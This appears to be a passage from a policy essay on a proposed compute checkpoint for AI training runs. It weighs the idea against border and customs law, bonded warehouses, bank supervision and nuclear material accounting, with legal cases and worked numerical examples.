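A compute checkpoint is much easier to operate than a border because it handles far fewer cases. American border officers inspect about a million people on a typical day. TRAC, which publishes data on federal enforcement, lists 19,768 convictions for improper entry in fiscal year 2026, apparently counting only the months to March. The earlier example had 20 covered training runs a year, so an office with 200 inspectors could assign ten to each run.

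Each failure is also more serious at a compute checkpoint than at a border. Border control can work even though many people evade it, because one person who slips through usually does little harm. If a single undeclared training run could produce a catastrophically dangerous model, catching 19 out of 20 undeclared runs would not be good enough. The record of border enforcement is therefore not evidence that a compute checkpoint would be reliable enough.

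### Most runs cross no border

The legal comparison is weakest where a training run takes place entirely within the United States. According to Santamaria, "entry" means coming from outside the country. In 2011, the Ninth Circuit reversed the convictions of two people who had tried to travel by boat from Saipan to Guam. Their route crossed international waters, but both islands are American territory, so they had not tried to enter the United States. Similarly, a California company that trains a model in Virginia is not entering the country.

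Congress could pass a statute that treats every large training run as unadmitted until the authority clears it. Immigration law already treats some foreigners inside the country as applicants for admission if no officer has admitted them. The statute would give officials a legal basis for stopping a run, but a data center in Virginia would still not count as a border for Fourth Amendment purposes.

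**Remote access.** A foreign customer can use American chips without anything physical crossing the border. The Korea Economic Institute points out that data protection law, unlike most export controls, already treats access as a kind of transfer. American export law does have a "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as exporting it. Lawmakers can therefore define a crossing by who gains access, as the pending Remote Access Security Act would do for chips.

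*Ramsey* offers some support for treating a cable as a border crossing, because the Supreme Court held that it made no difference whether a letter came by mail or in a traveler's luggage. But the statute in that case concerned smuggled merchandise, and the same argument would let officials search all international internet traffic without a warrant, which courts would be very reluctant to accept. Remote access strengthens the practical case for observing data centers, because officers at a port cannot detect it, but it does not give inspectors the powers of customs officers.

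The chips themselves do cross borders. Most of the advanced ones come from Taiwan, so many of those in American data centers came through an ordinary port of entry. Customs can compare each shipment with its invoice, and the authority could use these records to check what operators declare in the facility register. Chips made in the United States would need a separate count at the factory.

**Inspection abroad.** American officers already inspect passengers at some foreign airports, including Dublin's. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, admitting someone there has the same effect as admitting them on arrival. In 1996, Congress ordered new inspection stations in at least five of the ten foreign airports that sent the most inadmissible passengers. The United States could make agreements with its allies to clear training runs at their data centers in the same way. This would reduce the incentive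 to train abroad, but only in countries that agreed to host inspectors.

**AI systems as immigrants.** At Davos in 2026, the historian Yuval Noah Harari asked leaders whether their countries would recognize "AI immigrants" as legal persons, the writer Bernard Marr reports. Harari meant finished AI systems that work in a country and affect its jobs and culture. A chatbot that operates from abroad would be an immigrant in this sense, even if nobody had trained it on local chips. A compute checkpoint regulates the use of chips, and it would work the same way whether or not the finished model was a legal person.

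### Size is visible, danger is not

The inspector in *Ramsey* noticed that an envelope was heavy, opened it and tested the powder. At a compute checkpoint, billing records and meters show only how large a training run is, and there is no quick test for whether it is dangerous. This weakens the case for checkpoints, because they may clear a small but very dangerous run, while inspectors at a port of entry can stop even a small package of heroin.

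Immigration officers also can't know what a visitor will do next month, so they rely on documents, records and sworn answers, and the law punishes people who lie. A checkpoint for training runs could likewise require a named executive to swear to the declaration. Prosecutors could then charge that executive if the declaration was false, though the oath would not reveal a dangerous model.

Customs law offers a useful model for having outsiders do technical checks. An importer can pay an accredited private laboratory to test a sample, and Customs must accept the result unless its own laboratory has tested the goods. Customs can fine a laboratory up to $100,000 for breaking the conditions of its accreditation, but not for an honest difference of professional opinion. Developers could similarly pay accredited auditors to re-execute parts of a training run, and the authority could keep the right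 to repeat any test.

The importer has to certify that the sample came from the shipment. At a checkpoint, a signature would be too weak as evidence, so the auditor would need logged hashes to link the model to the declared run.

Under the 1789 customs law, officers who suspected fraud after goods had entered could open packages only in front of at least two "reputable merchants". Auditors from outside both the company and the government could likewise act as witnesses when an inspector examines a developer's code.

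### Trained weights can leave

A port of entry exists mainly to control what comes in, but a data center can take in harmless training data and send out a dangerous model. The imagined model's weights take up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive and would take less than 15 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second link. If the authority waits until the end of the run to inspect the model, the developer may already have a copy elsewhere.

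Customs holds goods until it has examined them or releases them on bond. For compute, the authority could similarly let a suspicious run continue but require the weights to stay in the data center until it finished investigating. The developer would post a bond and lose it if it moved the weights before then. This would cost far less than pausing the run, because the chips would keep working.

The provider could enforce such a rule with its existing meters on outgoing data, although a developer might evade them by compressing the weights or sending them slowly among ordinary traffic. The rule would be hardest to enforce at a developer's own site, where the developer controls the network.

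The need to control what leaves a data center therefore strengthens the case for a checkpoint there. A port of entry is only a partial comparison, because the checkpoint must also control exits. Appeals courts have applied the border-search exception to people and goods leaving the country, but that would not help with model weights that a developer moved within the country, such as from Virginia to Texas.

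### A foreign firm rents a cluster in Virginia

Suppose a Brazilian company rents 30,000 H100s in Virginia for 90 days. Two of its engineers fly in with some of the training data on hard drives. The company sends the rest by cable, and its other staff control the run from São Paulo.

| Event | Under port-of-entry law | Under a compute checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| The engineers arrive | Officers inspect them and can refuse entry | No effect, because the company can control the run from Brazil |
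| The hard drives arrive | Officers can inspect them, but courts disagree about forensic searches | The company submits a hash of the data before training |
| The other data arrives by cable | No customs inspection | The same duty to submit a hash |
| The run starts | Nothing to present to an officer | The provider checks the owners' identities and confirms the declaration |
| An alarm goes off on day 20 | No power over the run | The authority can ask questions, order a pause or hold the weights |
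| The finished weights go to Brazil by cable | No customs inspection, though export controls may apply | The authority clears the run before the weights leave |

Port-of-entry law covers only the parts of this project that the company could easily do without, since it could leave the engineers at home and send all the data by cable. The checkpoint would apply equally to data sent by cable and data carried on hard drives, but it would need its own legislation, because customs powers over the drives don't extend to the cluster.

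The company's nationality would not automatically give officials the broad powers they have over immigration. *Disaggregating “Immigration Law”* (Lindsay, 2016) explains that courts defer heavily to the government on immigration, but that a noncitizen who deals with the government in another role, such as a business licensee, has the same constitutional protections as a citizen. Renting chips is a business activity, so a Brazilian company with an American subsidiary would have a good claim to those protections, though a company with no presence in the country would have a weaker one.

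The government could reply that foreign access to advanced chips is a matter of national security. It would have some support from *Mathews v. Diaz* (1976), which Lindsay criticizes. The Supreme Court upheld a five-year residency rule for some noncitizens seeking federal medical insurance, and it connected the rule to foreign relations even though the rule concerned a domestic benefit. A court might defer in the same way to a rule on foreign customers' training runs. The comparison with a port of entry is therefore strongest for foreign firms, but most of the leading developers that an American checkpoint would cover are American.

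### Warehouses, banks and nuclear material

A bonded warehouse is a private building where imported goods can stay under customs control, usually for up to five years. Under the U.S. Code's *General orders*, carriers must notify a bonded warehouse when imports have missing or doubtful papers. A bonded warehouse suits compute better than a border crossing because control lasts for months and a private operator is responsible for what leaves. It would be a good model for holding trained weights.

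Unlike most goods in a warehouse, though, a model changes throughout training. American distilleries were a closer match. Until 1980, federal officers worked inside them and kept government locks on their warehouses to stop anyone from removing untaxed spirits. The government then switched mainly to records and audits. A compute authority might do the same after some years of resident inspection, if developers' records proved reliable. But nobody can recover a stolen model, whereas the distillery officers only had to protect tax revenue, which the government could recover later.

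Bank supervision is probably the best overall model for a domestic rule. A bank needs a charter to operate and has to accept examination in return. Federal law requires a full on-site examination of most large banks at least once a year. Examiners can see the whole business and must keep what they learn confidential. None of this depends on a border, so it fits American developers as well as foreign ones. It also suits an industry with a few large companies that need supervision for years.

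A bank's accounts record in dollars most of what an examiner needs to know, while a cloud company's bills don't show what a model has learned. Bank supervision also assumes that the examiner knows where the banks are, so a similar system for data centers would not help find an unregistered one.

**Nuclear material accounting.** For a treaty, nuclear safeguards fit better because they don't require the inspected state's courts or companies to be trustworthy. The IAEA's inspectors check whether a site's nuclear material adds up:

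material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The same sum works for chips. Suppose a site starts the quarter with 50,000 H100s, receives 5,000 and sends 2,000 away. It should end the quarter with 53,000. If inspectors find 52,600, the operator has to explain the missing 400. Those chips could complete a training run of 10^24 operations in 90 days.

Nuclear safeguards also tie how often inspectors visit to how quickly a state could misuse the material. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb and aims to detect the diversion of that amount within a month if the plutonium is ready for use in a weapon. A data center rated at 10^20 operations per second needs about 34 days for a training run of 10^26 operations, so monthly checks would come just in time. By the earlier estimate, Microsoft's Atlanta site could finish the same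 run in about six days if it used all its chips, so monthly checks would be much too slow.

The accounting works less well for the computing itself, because an unused chip-hour, unlike unused plutonium, leaves nothing for an inspector to measure later. So although inspectors can count chips every few months, meters have to record the computing as it happens.
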